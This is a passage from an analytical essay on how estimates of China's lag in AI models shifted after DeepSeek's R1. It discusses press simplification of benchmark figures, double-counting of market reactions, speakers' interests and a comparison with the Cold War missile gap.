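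One reason is that people need to compare a score with something they recognise. V2 matched GPT-4 when GPT-4 was 14 months old, while R1 came close to a product that OpenAI had just begun selling at a high price. R1's gain in capability was smaller, but outsiders could grasp the comparison much more easily.

People also trust what they can try, as the Chinese reaction to ChatGPT had shown. DeepSeek's app made R1 easy for the public to use, whereas most of V3's early audience had encountered it as a technical paper and a set of files.

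Two cases limit this explanation. Wu Dao 2.0 had no public interface, but it impressed newspapers and apparently Schmidt. Most of the public ignored R1-Lite-Preview, although it was free to use. A usable product seems to matter mainly because it lets millions of people form an opinion without relying on experts, but they first have to hear of it. Specialists and journalists may be persuaded by much less.

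The press supplies some of that attention and often removes the qualifications. When the 2026 AI Index came out, the headline of Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) repeated Stanford's conclusion but added "near". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) said that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating. The earlier range covers gaps on three benchmarks at the end of 2023 and omits a fourth, on which the gap was smallest. Because the figures use different measures, subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the gap narrowed.

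A smaller error had a similar effect that summer. The British AI Security Institute had tested models only on hacking, but the Indian broadcaster NDTV introduced the institute's results by saying that Chinese models performed at the level of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Markets and newspapers can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. The observer who started at 20% might read about a new model and revise the expected lag to 11.1 months. If share prices fall the next day and the observer treats the fall as an equally strong, independent sign, the probability of the short lag rises to 96% and the expected lag falls to 6.7 months. But the investors sold because of the same model, so their reaction added little or no information about it. Stanford HAI described the fall of over a trillion dollars in market value after R1 as temporary, and the recovery didn't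 show that China had fallen behind again.

Amplification can't have started the change, however, because Schmidt and some developers had revised their views two months before the market fell.

Speakers' interests explain the direction of their statements better than the timing. American companies had wanted contracts and lighter rules for years before R1, and iFlytek wanted state support both before and after ChatGPT. Constant motives can't by themselves explain a sudden shift in one week. A release gives people with a stake new material, and they can choose which releases to talk about. Sacks cited K3's success to argue against regulation, but he could have used it equally well to argue for stricter export controls.

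Self-interest probably does more to sustain a mistaken estimate. Raimondo could cite a lead of a couple of years to defend the export controls, and Tsai could blame them for a two-year lag. Both therefore had little reason to challenge an inflated estimate of about two years. Agreement between an American official and a Chinese chairman made the estimate look well supported, although neither had offered a measurement.

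### The missile gap

The usual comparison is with the Cold War "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans concluded that it was also ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence estimates of the late 1950s allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a National Intelligence Estimate, since declassified, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the gap had been in America's favour.

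Wu Dao 2.0 is the closest parallel, because observers saw an impressive demonstration, could not inspect what was behind it and assumed much broader strength. R1 fits less well because DeepSeek published the model and anyone with enough computing power could test it. The main American error of 2023 and early 2024 also differs, because Americans underestimated China.

Missiles are also easier to count than abilities are to measure. Once analysts had good photographs, they could settle how many launchers there were, but two honest testers can still disagree about a language model because they chose different tasks. However, Americans waited almost four years for a reliable count of Soviet missiles, while British and American testers measured Kimi K3's hacking ability in about a week. A closer modern counterpart to a hidden missile is a model that a laboratory has finished but not released,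 although satellite photographs cannot show what such a model can do.
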